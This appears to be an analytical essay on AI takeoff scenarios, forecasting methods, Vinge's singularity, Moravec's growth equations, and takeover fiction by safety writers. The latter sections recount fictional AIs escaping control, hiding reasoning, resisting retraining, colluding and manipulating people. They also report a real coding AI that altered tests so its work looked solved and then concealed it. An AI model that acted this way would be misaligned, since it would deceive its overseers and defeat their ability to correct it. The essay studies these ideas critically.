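# Scenario exercises and science fiction about AI takeoff: how they shape expectations and how well they forecast

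## What takeoff scenarios are and how they differ from forecasts

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeoff scenario is a connected account of one way that period could go, covering who builds the systems, what they can do at each stage, and how rivals and governments respond. Researchers, AI companies, policy institutes and novelists have produced them. Some are short stories, some are dated timelines with footnotes, and some come from role-playing exercises in which participants make up the plot as they go.

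A takeoff is called fast or slow depending on how long it lasts, but people measure this differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counted minutes to days as fast, months to years as moderate, and decades to centuries as slow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which economic output doubles over some four-year period before it ever doubles within a single year. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the American policy research organisation RAND, point out that the same takeoff can be fast by one definition but not the other. If AI improves very quickly inside a company that has not yet released it, the takeoff is fast by Bostrom's definition even though economic output barely changes. The review mostly follows Bostrom and measures takeoff by AI's abilities.

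### Good's argument

The classic argument for expecting a fast takeoff comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Suppose someone builds a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people ever need to make. He favoured building it early and opened the paper by asserting that human survival depends on doing so.

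Most writers now say superintelligence where Good said ultraintelligence, and mean AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that each improvement speeds up the next. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, drives the loop, but it can happen without an explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) applies the term recursive self-improvement even to cases where humans still do almost all the work, or where the gains soon fizzle out.

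Ord also works out what an explosion would require. The usual model writes A for the capability of AI and sets its growth rate at dA/dt = kAʳ, where k is a constant and r expresses how strongly present capability feeds further improvement. At r = 1 growth is exponential. Above 1 the curve bends towards a vertical line, a date at which the formula gives infinite capability. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, since the formula would stop fitting first. The usual model leaves out the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around the loop. If building a successor always takes six months, only twenty successors fit into a decade, and the curve never becomes vertical however large each improvement is. If the first takes twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on, each taking half as long as the last, then infinitely many fit into two years. The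 speed of a takeoff therefore depends partly on practical limits, such as how far anyone can shorten a training run.

Critics can also question other parts of Good's argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote it as numbered premises: there will be AI at human level, soon afterwards AI beyond the most intelligent human, and soon after that AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. This assumes that intelligence can be compared across systems and that nothing stops capable systems from building better ones. Chalmers calls the things that might stop them defeaters, and lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. The premises also don't specify what goals the machines would have, and much of the later worry concerns misaligned AI, whose goals differ from those its developers intended.

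Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and he was wrong. That error doesn't refute his argument, because its premises don't imply a date.

### One event, told four ways

An AI company that automates its own research would be running the loop Good described, and companies already hand parts of this work to AI. A forecaster, a scenario writer, an exercise organiser and a novelist could all use this example, but they would do quite different things with it.

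A forecaster makes a claim about the future that someone can later score, usually with a date and a probability. For example, a forecaster might give a 30% chance that, by the end of 2029, some company reaches an AI R&D multiplier of 10, meaning that AI research goes ten times faster with AI help than it would without it. One common scoring rule squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, so this forecast would score 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, and lower is better. A single score means little, but about thirty of every hundred things to which a good forecaster gives 30% should happen, and other people can use a record like that to judge how far to trust the next forecast. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers underuse forecasts partly because a probability isn't enough to decide what to do. An official who hears that something has a 20% chance still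 doesn't know whether a given policy would change that chance.

A scenario writer would describe the same event as a sequence of steps. In January, the company's AI agents run most of the experiments overnight. By June, the human researchers only read summaries. In August, the safety team finds that the newest model has misreported its own test results, a rival is two months behind, and the chief executive has a week to decide whether to continue training. If August passes and none of this happens, the writer was not wrong, because they never said it would. But a scenario can still be flawed. In *Political-Military Scenarios* (1967), the military analyst Harvey DeWeerd asked writers to avoid unexplained leaps and internal contradictions, and to account for every difference from the present. A scenario also fails, though less obviously, when it leaves out something that turns out to matter.

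DeWeerd thought scenarios were more robust than predictions, because one mistake ruins the prediction of a single event, while a good scenario can hold up despite a weak element. That is fair if the purpose is to think through a problem, but a whole scenario is less likely to come true than any single event in it. If ten steps are each 90% likely, given the ones before, the chance that all of them happen is about 35%. Every added detail lowers that chance, even though detail tends to make a story more convincing. Sarma and colleagues report that defenders of detailed scenarios say critics have to name the step they find implausible, while sceptics answer that a series of steps can each be plausible and still be implausible together.

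A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based simulation in which only the opening of the story is written beforehand. One person plays an AI company's chief executive, and others play a rival firm, the White House and perhaps the AI itself. A facilitator introduces events, such as AI taking over most of the company's research, asks the players how they respond, and decides what happens next. Because the exercise is not a forecast, it has not failed if the players agree to pause and a real company later continues. It fails if the players behave unlike the people they represent, or if the facilitator's rulings settle the ending in advance. DeWeerd recalled a war game with no opening scenario and no political players, in which the person playing Britain responded to a Soviet threat by moving the British army to Colorado. The findings of a sound exercise are often practical. For example, it might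 reveal that two officials each thought the other had the authority to stop a training run.

The novelist might follow one engineer at the company who notices that the model's answers have changed. A novel isn't wrong if its events never happen, and it can give people a sense of what living through such a year would be like, which a probability can't. Sarma and colleagues go further and credit science fiction with "predictive value for discontinuous change", citing cyberspace, ubiquitous social media and the attention economy. This evidence is thin because it lists three hits without counting the misses. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Kahn, Herman*, science fiction's predictions were about as accurate as the professional futurology of the 1960s and 1970s, which also had both hits and misses.

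Works often fit more than one of these kinds. AI 2027, a widely read story from 2025, is a scenario that its authors also offered as a forecast. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) found "considerable self-avowed confusion" among scholars over what the word "scenario" means. To classify a work, it usually helps to ask what its author would have to concede if events turned out differently.

### From war games to oil

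The military borrowed the word "scenario" from film and radio. DeWeerd first heard it applied to a military event in 1944, when a general asked for the "scenario" of a recent one. DeWeerd thought it was a joke. In the following decade, RAND began to use war games in many of its studies for the US Defense Department. RAND, as quoted on opanalytics.ca, claims to have pioneered the use of alternative futures there, with Herman Kahn and Olaf Helmer as the key figures.

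The opening scenarios of early war games could be two sentences long. DeWeerd wrote that while the United States had overwhelming nuclear superiority, writers only had to say that the Soviet Union had launched a surprise atomic attack, without giving a reason. Once the Soviet Union could do serious damage in return, planners had to think about limited wars. To explain the limits, writers had to set out each country's alliances, aims and terms for ending the fighting.

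Kahn became the best known of the analysts who tried to think through nuclear war. He later founded the Hudson Institute, according to Linda Hall Library's *Herman Kahn* (2022). In Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, he argues that scenarios break the habit of assuming that the future will resemble the present, and that they force analysts to work through details they could skip in an abstract discussion. Scenarios can also serve as artificial "case histories" where real examples are few. This last use mattered a great deal to nuclear planners, because no two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war.

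Critics charged that scenarios might be so far from reality as to mislead. Kahn replied that nobody uses them to predict, and that critics can't be sure what is unrealistic about a future nobody has seen. He said they should criticise the particular scenario and leave the method alone. His reply is reasonable, but it makes the method very hard to fault. DeWeerd's favourite example has a similar weakness. In 1940 Matthew Ridgway, later a famous general, wrote a war-game opening in which Japan attacked the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, and fellow officers called it too improbable to be a proper basis for a manoeuvre. The story is a good warning against hasty dismissal, but it doesn't show how many other improbable openings never happened.

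DeWeerd was franker than Kahn about the abuse of scenarios. He warned that some people write a scenario expressly to make a particular weapon or strategy look good, and he called this practice dangerous and objectionable. Six years later, in *A Contextual Approach to Scenario Construction*, DeWeerd (1973) said the main deficiency of defence scenarios was that their authors usually wrote them for a crisis or war the customer had already picked. Both complaints are worth remembering when reading AI scenarios, because many of their authors have a policy to recommend.

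Business took up the method through the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Pierre Wack, who led much of the work there, described it in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985). He objected that forecasts assume tomorrow will be much like today. They are usually right, so managers come to rely on them, but forecasts fail at the big shifts, when managers need them most.

Wack's early attempts failed. For Shell's French company, he combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and whether France would open up its oil market, into four scenarios that gave managers nothing to act on. In September 1972 his team tried a more pointed approach. In one family of scenarios, an oil supply crisis arrived around 1975. Another family, which the planners largely disbelieved, described the comfortable future that many managers took for granted and set out the conditions it required. One version needed three miracles: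 huge oil finds in every region at once, producing countries willing to pump as much as their customers wanted, and no war or accident that required spare capacity. Top management paid attention, but no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios in the months that followed.

After that result, Wack's team stopped trying to produce a good document about the future and set out to change how decision-makers saw the world. In 1973, before the oil embargo that October, the team used its scenarios to tell exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and refiners that their industry was about to become a low-growth one.

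Shell's scenarios included a confident forecast, although Harvard Business Review (2013) later wrote that scenario planning in Shell's style "has never really been about predicting the future". In his own account, Wack separated what is uncertain from what is predetermined, as when heavy rain on the upper Ganges means a flood downstream within days. He counted the oil price rise as predetermined, with only its timing and size uncertain. It's therefore hard to say how much of Shell's preparation came from the storytelling and how much from being right about oil. The account is also a retrospective by one of the method's inventors.

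### Why takeoff draws people to these methods

Takeoff has no real examples, which makes it an extreme case of the shortage Kahn described. Sarma and colleagues write mainly about forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. They argue that nobody has a track record on a one-time event that has not occurred, and that skill on short, well-defined questions may not carry over to it. They cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts. Extending trend lines is safer, but it assumes continuity, and a fast takeoff would be a sudden break in the trend. They suggest that narrative and simulation may be especially useful for reasoning about such breaks. The early steps of a takeoff, such as how much of a company's research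 AI does by a given date, can still be forecast and scored in the usual way.

Speed is another reason. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while people and institutions kept making decisions at their usual pace. If the Cuban Missile Crisis had unfolded ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in it, thought that having to decide within a day would have led to a much riskier choice. If takeoff would leave so little time to deliberate, people have to do some of the deliberating beforehand, which is close to what Wack wanted Shell's managers to do.

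The RAND review (language models drafted most of its prose, under human direction and checking) recommends something similar for governments. It advises officials to use AI forecasts to structure scenarios, and to pick scenarios that are plausible, consequential and require preparation, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. But someone still has to judge how likely a scenario is to decide whether it is plausible. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that money and attention given to a fast takeoff are not available for something else, and add that pointing to catastrophic risks can justify almost any amount of precaution.

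## Vernor Vinge and the intelligence explosion in science fiction

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University, wrote science fiction about superhuman minds from the 1960s on. In 1993 he turned the central idea of these stories into a prediction with a date. He called the arrival of superhuman intelligence the singularity, a word that AI researchers and executives still use. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote equations to describe the singularity. The idea passed from fiction into research, although parts of it had originally come from research.

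### Stories about minds beyond the human

The magazine *Analog* published Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!" in 1966. Its hero is Norman Simmons, a chimpanzee whom surgeons have given human-level intelligence and, according to Wikipedia's *Bookworm, Run!*, a wireless link to his brain. A human author can write such a character because Norman ends up about as clever as the author. Vinge then proposed a story about a human who gets the same treatment, but *Analog*'s editor, John W. Campbell, replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. *YouCannotWriteThatStory*, a note on the website Zhurnaly, suggests that Campbell thought nobody could describe superhuman thinking in terms a human would understand.

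Much of Vinge's later fiction works around Campbell's objection. *True Names* (1981) stops just short of the event. Two hackers seize a large part of the world's computing power to fight an unknown enemy, and briefly perceive everything the network touches. Vinge describes how this feels, then has them give up the power. The enemy turns out to be a program that imitates a person but runs so slowly that it can only exchange messages with long delays.

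In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), characters own devices that enclose them in a bubble where time stops. Some of them skip the twenty-third century this way and come out to find everyone else gone. They disagree about whether humanity became something greater or was killed, and Vinge never settles the matter. Those who entered their bubbles last have far better equipment than the rest, which shows how quickly technology was advancing before everyone disappeared.

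In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the laws of nature vary across the galaxy and limit how intelligent anything can become in each zone. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where machines never get far past human level, while godlike Powers live beyond the galaxy's edge. Human researchers wake an ancient and hostile Power, and the plot follows people who flee inwards, to where it is weaker. In replies to critics in 1998, Vinge described the zones as a playing field for trying out different possibilities. In *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), which is set in the Slow Zone, the singularity has failed to happen and technology has levelled off for thousands of years. Other novelists had their characters ban intelligent machines, as Frank Herbert did in *Dune*.

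### The 1993 essay

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) described four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend largely on improvements in computer hardware, which had been steady for decades. Citing Moravec's *Mind Children*, Vinge expected hardware to support greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years to prevent his prediction from being postponed indefinitely: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

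Vinge's prediction is nearly a forecast, but it gives dates without a probability or a test for whether a system is more intelligent than people. As of late 2026, its window had four years left. The essay is more useful in describing what would happen if the prediction were wrong. If the brain turned out to compute far more than most experts believed, Vinge expected hardware progress to flatten in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design of increasingly complex chips.

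By 1998 Vinge thought software was the more likely obstacle to the singularity. He suggested that programs might improve only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so that each tenfold gain in hardware would add the same small amount. He proposed watching how people built very large systems. If they kept to conventional software engineering, he would bet on software being the obstacle. If they turned to "non-deterministic, biological approaches", he thought the singularity was probably coming, and that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be easiest to describe as if they were animals. This was a good sign to pick, since developers now train neural networks instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and the method had its breakthrough in image recognition in 2012. But Vinge made many guesses in those years. In September 1998 he ranked a very fast takeoff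 from huge numbers of small networked processors as the most probable, and AI has not developed that way so far.

### Can an author portray a smarter mind?

In the essay, Vinge extended Campbell's objection from one story to the whole future. He thought the science fiction writers who try to work out in detail what technology will do were the first to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place unknowable things millions of years away, but careful extrapolation now put them within decades. He reasoned that once superhuman minds drive progress, what happens depends on thoughts no human can have, so no human can predict it. If that is right, it limits forecasters and scenario writers as much as novelists.

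One of Vinge's own distinctions weakens the argument. He called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity", and a mind of a better kind "strong superhumanity". He thought speed alone couldn't turn the first into the second, since a dog's mind would probably never reach a human insight even if it ran for a thousand years. Authors can imitate a faster mind by spending a month on something the character decides in a second, asking experts, or writing the solution first and planting the clues afterwards, which is how crime writers invent detectives cleverer than themselves. These methods don't help with strong superhumanity, because the author would never find the character's ideas.

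Even then, the author can predict some things. A beginner at chess can't guess a grandmaster's next move but can guess who will win. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's claim on the Extropians mailing list, where Hal Finney, a programmer, made a similar point about insects. A butterfly doesn't understand what people are doing, but it avoids large animals, and this protects it from people too. Finney concluded that humans might predict some simple things about far greater minds. The analogy somewhat overstates our ability, because natural selection shaped the butterfly's instincts over a very long history of encounters with large animals, and nobody has yet encountered a superintelligence.

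The economist Robin Hanson argued that anything with human-level understanding could grasp higher levels in a general way, though slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He still leaned towards unknowability, but he had come to take seriously a less extreme picture, in which a superhuman mind resembles a person with extraordinarily good intuition. He also weakened his claim, saying only that progress after the singularity would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. Hanson then gave up, complaining that Vinge now seemed to mean only that superhumans would bring big changes.

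The reduced claim is much easier to defend. An author can say something about what a superhuman mind wants, what resources it has and who is in its way, but its inventions and the details of its plans are guesswork. Vinge's own novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* fits this claim. Readers never follow the hostile Power's reasoning, but they understand that it wants to spread and that its victims should run. In scenarios that describe exactly how a superintelligence wins, those details are also guesswork.

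### Narrating the transition: *Accelerando*

Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) depicts the period that Vinge's characters skip. Its nine linked stories follow three generations of one family, and Stross regularly interrupts them to describe the current decade, including how much computing power exists, how much of it is still in human heads, and what has become of the economy. Early on, a freelance inventor gives his ideas away while software handles much of his memory. Later, machines take planets apart to build more computers, and the remaining people keep moving outwards, away from posthuman descendants whose economy they can't take part in.

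Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, cited Stross's novel as an example of what he called a soft takeoff, in which the transition takes years and people may disagree about when it began and ended. Stross's characters do disagree, and one dates the singularity to 1969, when the first data crossed the network that became the internet. Vinge's example of a hard takeoff was Greg Bear's "Blood Music", and he suggested that such a transition might take less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors.

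Stross doesn't really refute Campbell, because he stays with characters who are falling behind and keeps the most advanced minds mostly offstage. The slow takeoff makes the book possible by supplying decades of intermediate stages in which people still understand a good deal. A takeoff over a weekend would give a novelist very little to narrate between the ordinary world and the incomprehensible one. How often a kind of takeoff appears in novels therefore partly reflects how easy it is to write, which matters when using fiction as a guide to the future. In 1998 Vinge rated a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome, but his best-known novels take place after the event or far away from it.

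### Moravec's equations

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) modelled the singularity using the world's knowledge, W, and the speed of its computers, V. He assumed that V = exp(W), in units that make the constants disappear, so each extra unit of knowledge multiplies computing speed by the same factor. The model's outcome depends on who produces the knowledge.

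Suppose first that a constant number of people do this work at a steady pace, without help from computers. Then dW/dt = 1. If W = 0 at t = 0, then W = t and V = exp(t). This is ordinary exponential growth, which Moravec identified with Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power.

Now suppose that computers produce all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed. Then dW/dt = V, and the solution goes as follows:

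1. Since V = exp(W), the equation becomes dW/dt = exp(W).
2. Moving W to one side gives exp(−W) dW = dt.
3. Integrating both sides gives −exp(−W) = t + C, where C is a constant. Setting the clock so that C = 0 leaves exp(−W) = −t, which requires t to be negative.
4. Taking logarithms gives W = −log(−t), which is the same as log(−1/t).
5. Therefore V = exp(W) = −1/t.

Both solutions agree with Moravec's. In the second, each doubling of V takes half as long as the one before. V is 1 at t = −1, 10 at t = −0.1 and 100 at t = −0.01, and it becomes infinite at t = 0.

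Moravec considered a mixture more realistic, with people working steadily while computers gradually overtake them. Then dW/dt = 1 + V, which gives V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1). V also becomes infinite at t = 0, but long before that it looks like Moore's law. At t = −5 it differs from exp(t) by less than 1%. Someone measuring computer speeds at that point would have a hard time telling whether an explosion was coming.

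The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Moravec called V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching through more of it takes more computation. He also tried weaker assumptions, and found that growth is exponential if V equals W but the singularity returns if V equals W squared. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) more precisely locates the boundary between growth that reaches a singularity and growth that doesn't. If a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at a rate of x^2, it reaches a singularity at t = 1, and even a rate of x^1.01 produces one at t = 100. But a growth rate of x(1 + log x), which is also slightly faster than proportional to x, gives an extremely steep curve that never becomes infinite.

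Critics attacked the feedback loop. In *Re: Hans Moravec*, a mailing-list exchange from late 1999, Finney expected that diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating so many computers would slow it down. Another participant thought such exercises were attempts to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. The year before, Hanson had raised an empirical objection to a similar argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on AI risk. If research effort set the pace so directly, doubling the number of computer hardware designers should halve the time hardware takes to double in speed, and Hanson didn't think anyone would expect that. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the argument as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a technical case.

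Moravec's equations also treat improvement as continuous, with each gain in computer speed feeding back into research immediately, so they leave out the delay that Ord calls the generation time. With a fixed delay, growth at a rate of A², which would otherwise reach infinity at a finite date, becomes a double exponential, which is still very fast but remains finite at every date. Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can shorten the delay indefinitely. He concludes that growth faster than exponential, without a singularity, is "the default" for a process of this kind.

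Ord thinks the equations may still describe part of a takeoff well, while the delay is falling, just as an exponential can describe the early growth of a population that later levels off. He sketches a sequence in which AI first progresses at the pace of human research, then speeds up as machines take over the work, then settles into a faster exponential once the delay stops falling, and finally levels off. He also warns that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. He adds that even a constant speed-up of research could be dangerous.

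Vinge never predicted that anything would become infinite. In 1998 he told his critics that the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of the word "singularity". He used the word to mean a point where existing models stop working, and the infinity in Moravec's equations is best understood the same way.

### What researchers took from fiction

The best evidence of influence comes from researchers who name a story and say how it affected them. *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in the journal *AI & Society*, quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, recalling that after Isaac Asimov's robot story "Runaround" appeared in 1942, he "never stopped thinking about how minds might work". The quotation comes from a newspaper tribute to Asimov fifty years later, an occasion that gave Minsky good reason to be generous. It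 suggests that the story helped direct his curiosity, but he doesn't credit it with any particular technique. Minsky and John McCarthy, another founder, also wrote fiction, which shows little more than affection for the genre.

Moravec's titles show Vinge's influence, and he put a version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), on the website for his book *Robot*. But Vinge had used Moravec's hardware trend to set his predicted date, and he quoted Good on the intelligence explosion. Much of what researchers got from Vinge was therefore existing research, to which he had added a memorable name and a date. His fiction did contribute the idea that a human-level machine mind could run very slowly on weak hardware, for which he cited *True Names* in the essay.

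Yudkowsky also took up Vinge's singularity by name. In the 1998 debate he wrote that, given enough computing power and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could create a superhuman AI within five years. By 2001 he was publishing through the Singularity Institute. The word "singularity" spread widely after that. Johansen (2017), in *Science Fiction at the Far Side of Technology*, mentions hundreds of academic papers and an annual singularity conference at which Chalmers spoke, though people can use the word or attend a conference without accepting Vinge's prediction.

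Modern models of an intelligence explosion resemble Moravec's, but most have a different origin. Ord traces several to a 1995 theory of economic growth and calls the earlier work by Moravec and other computer scientists "little-known". So similar equations would be poor evidence that today's modellers got the idea from a novelist.

The same caution applies to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, which presents Vinge as early to an idea that all the major AI companies later took up. The article names nobody who got the idea from him, and it credits him with sentences about an ultraintelligent machine that he was quoting from Good. It also quotes OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, writing that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". Altman's language comes from discussions of the singularity, but it doesn't show why OpenAI builds its systems.

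Vinge's 1998 replies also contain a short plot in which two countries run secret military programmes to build a superintelligence, each convinced that whoever succeeds first will win permanently. They spy on each other with better and better technology until the race is in its final hours, and both take enormous risks. Later scenarios and games about the United States and China have much the same plot. Their designers may have taken it from Vinge or from the Cold War, which may also have been Vinge's source.

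## Takeover stories written by AI researchers and safety advocates

Vinge made his prediction in an essay and explored other possibilities in his novels. Some AI researchers and safety advocates have since written stories to support an argument about the real world. Most of these stories are about a takeover, in which an AI, or a small group that controls one, gains more power than any government can resist.

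The physicist Max Tegmark and the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen each wrote one long takeover story, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote one together. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has written many very short ones for his newsletter, *Import AI*.

### How the takeovers happen

Tegmark (2017) opens *Life 3.0*, a popular book about the future of AI, with a story in which people stay in charge. It follows the Omega Team, a group inside a large technology company. In the text that Nautilus printed as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017), most of their colleagues regard them as dreamers who are always decades away from their goal. The team builds Prometheus, an AI that is especially good at programming AI, and sets it to redesign itself. Within a day, it has gone through several versions and outclasses the team at AI programming. The Omegas keep it cut off from the internet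 and use it to make money, first from online piecework and later from films and from inventions sold through front companies. They spend the money on news channels, which win the public's trust, and use that trust to shift politics in country after country until their alliance runs the world.

In the previous story, the takeoff lasts a day, but the takeover lasts far longer because it depends on people watching films and voting. Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) fits both into about a week. A researcher starts a routine experiment and goes out to the bars. Overnight, HQU, the AI being trained, finds a better design and forms a concept of itself as an agent in a world. It has read a web page about an evil AI called Clippy, and it considers whether it might be Clippy. It also realizes that an AI in control of its own reward, the score it is trained to increase,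 could set that score as high as it liked.

HQU copies itself out of the company, steals money to buy computing power, spreads to about a billion devices and keeps people busy quarrelling online. A government laboratory has a much larger AI that people can audit at every step, but the auditing makes it slow. When it finally raises the alarm, the managers who read the warning lack the authority to act, so they order a second check. By the following Friday, Clippy has trained a successor that equals or beats the best humans at almost everything.

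Yudkowsky and Soares devote the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to a story about an AI called Sable. Its makers run it overnight on a huge number of chips to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable reasons in a form they can't read, and it realises that further training would change what it wants, so it finds a way to protect its goals. The company then puts Sable to work for customers. Copies of Sable cooperate in secret, get one copy out of the company's control, and gather money and human helpers. Sable isn't yet superintelligent, and it holds back from building a smarter successor because it can't be sure the successor would share its goals, the same problem its makers had. It causes a pandemic that leaves people dependent on AI for treatment, and they give it more and more computing power. Superintelligence arrives only near the end, and then everyone dies.

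Clark's stories, which he calls Tech Tales, are often a page or less and share no plot. Many are invented documents. For example, "Seventeen ways to Get Rich during the Singularity" is written as an online article from shortly before an upheaval that Clark calls the uplift. He seldom narrates the takeoff itself, so readers rarely learn how long it took or what drove it. He is more definite in the factual part of the newsletter, where he writes that we are in "the early stages of the singularity", meaning that science and technology are advancing faster than people can make sense of them. His evidence is research that AI systems carry out mostly by themselves.

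### The steps that carry the argument

Prometheus's first day is Good's argument retold as a plot. Tegmark adds the claim that such an AI needs no robots or weapons, because money and persuasion are enough. Readers debated this claim in the comments under the journalist Kelsey Piper's review of the Sable book in The Argument. One pointed out that many academics are much smarter than the people who run the country but gain almost nothing from it. Another replied that differences among humans are too small to show what a really large gap would do. Piper thought an AI could probably change the world massively by paying and persuading people. Tegmark's story isn't evidence for either side, because he decides how well Prometheus's films sell.

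Gwern's plot needs two strokes of luck. First, a small experiment produces an AI with a concept of itself, which the researchers in the story expected only from models at least a hundred times larger than their biggest. Then, midweek, Clippy discovers a training method that finishes decades of work in days. Gwern acknowledges that without this method, people would have shut Clippy down long before its successor was ready. The story's pace therefore depends on an invention that Gwern can't describe, and Vinge ran into the same limit when writing about smarter minds.

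Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that researchers have built a prototype virus that uses AI models to break into computers and then runs those models on the machines it has infected. This makes Clippy's spread more plausible, but not its leap in training.

In Gwern's story, the AI Clippy uses about 100,000 times as much computing power in its first week as the original experiment, and about 1,000 times as much as the largest AI run before it. Gwern concludes that Clippy accounts for 90% of all the computing ever spent on the largest runs, but the formula in the same passage gives about 99.9%. The error doesn't affect the plot, but it shows that the numbers in a story can look more carefully worked out than they are.

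Sable's story assumes that an AI can develop goals nobody chose. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this can happen because developers grow an AI through training rather than writing it line by line. In an interview with Persuasion, Soares gave the real example of a coding AI that changed the tests to make a problem look solved. When users complained, it admitted the mistake, then did the same thing again and hid it. Soares took this as a sign that the AI knew, in some sense, what its users wanted and did something else anyway.

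The example supports the claim about goals, but the story also depends on a second claim, that developers get only one chance. *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* calls it a large ask to solve an unprecedented engineering problem "on the first critical try". Developers get many tries with weaker systems, such as the coding AI, but people disagree about whether the lessons from those tries still hold once a system is strong enough to resist correction. The book's plot assumes that they don't.

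### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky himself had warned against relying on stories. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complained that people discussing AI cite *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as if the films were cases to learn from. An author chooses what happens in a story, so its events reflect what the author thought of, not how often such things occur. A story also has to settle on one outcome, whereas a careful analyst would spread their belief over many. Remembering that a film is made up is not enough, because it has already influenced where the viewer starts thinking. Psychologists have since tested similar effects on readers.

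Gwern's plot depends on this mistake. HQU assigns a 0.001% probability to being Clippy, reasoning that "fiction predicts the real world often". The imagined reward is so large that even this tiny probability shifts its behaviour a little towards what Clippy would do. HQU then treats the shift as further evidence that it is Clippy, and the probability climbs to 0.1% and keeps rising.

Writers of takeover stories usually say that they are showing one possible route, and that the real one would probably be different. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman explained why this might still be worth doing. If a takeover is at all likely, there should be many ways for it to happen, so it shouldn't be hard to describe a few, like samples from a distribution. He granted that our plans would be worse than those of a superintelligence that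 had thought about it for the equivalent of thousands of years.

I think a takeover story with no absurd step removes one objection to the idea of an AI takeover, since it would count against the idea if nobody could write such a story. But these stories aren't a random sample of possible outcomes, because their writers were already worried about takeover when they chose them. Someone else could write just as many stories in which an engineer checks the logs and catches the problem in time.

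*The real fanfic is the friends we made along the way*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that much of the fiction there is bad because it resembles a school exercise in which John steals two of Bobby's three apples. The comparison also shows how to read a takeover story. Like the exercise, the story illustrates reasoning and isn't evidence of how often such events happen. If the argument is sound, it should hold without the story.

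Clark easily passes this test because no argument depends on his stories, and they describe so many incompatible futures that nobody could mistake one for the expected one. Tegmark also passes, because later in *Life 3.0* he tells versions in which Prometheus escapes, considers slower takeoffs, and describes a dozen very different long-term outcomes, asking readers which they would prefer. SuperSummary's study guide to *Life 3.0* describes the tale as a way to introduce readers to speculation about what is possible, which seems fair.

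Gwern states an equally modest aim, to "stretch your imagination" about a fast takeoff that uses only known kinds of machine learning. The presentation is more ambitious, because the web page hides its links until the reader reaches the end and then reveals that much of the apparent technobabble refers to real research. In the Alignment Forum discussion of the post, a reader who took the references seriously said they couldn't tell what structure the references were meant to support. That criticism seems correct to me. The papers show that many of the steps have some basis, but not that one step would lead to the next.

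Yudkowsky and Soares only partly respect the limit. They tell readers that events won't follow the Sable story and that they are confident only about the ending. They also argue for that ending in the first part of the book, so a reader could skip the story without missing any of the reasoning. They avoid dates too, as a reply under Piper's review noted. But the title presents the ending as certain, and the book has no companion story in which the company catches Sable in time. A reader gripped by the story could easily become more confident in the title's claim, even though the story gives no reason for that.

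### Christiano's account and the Hugging Face attack

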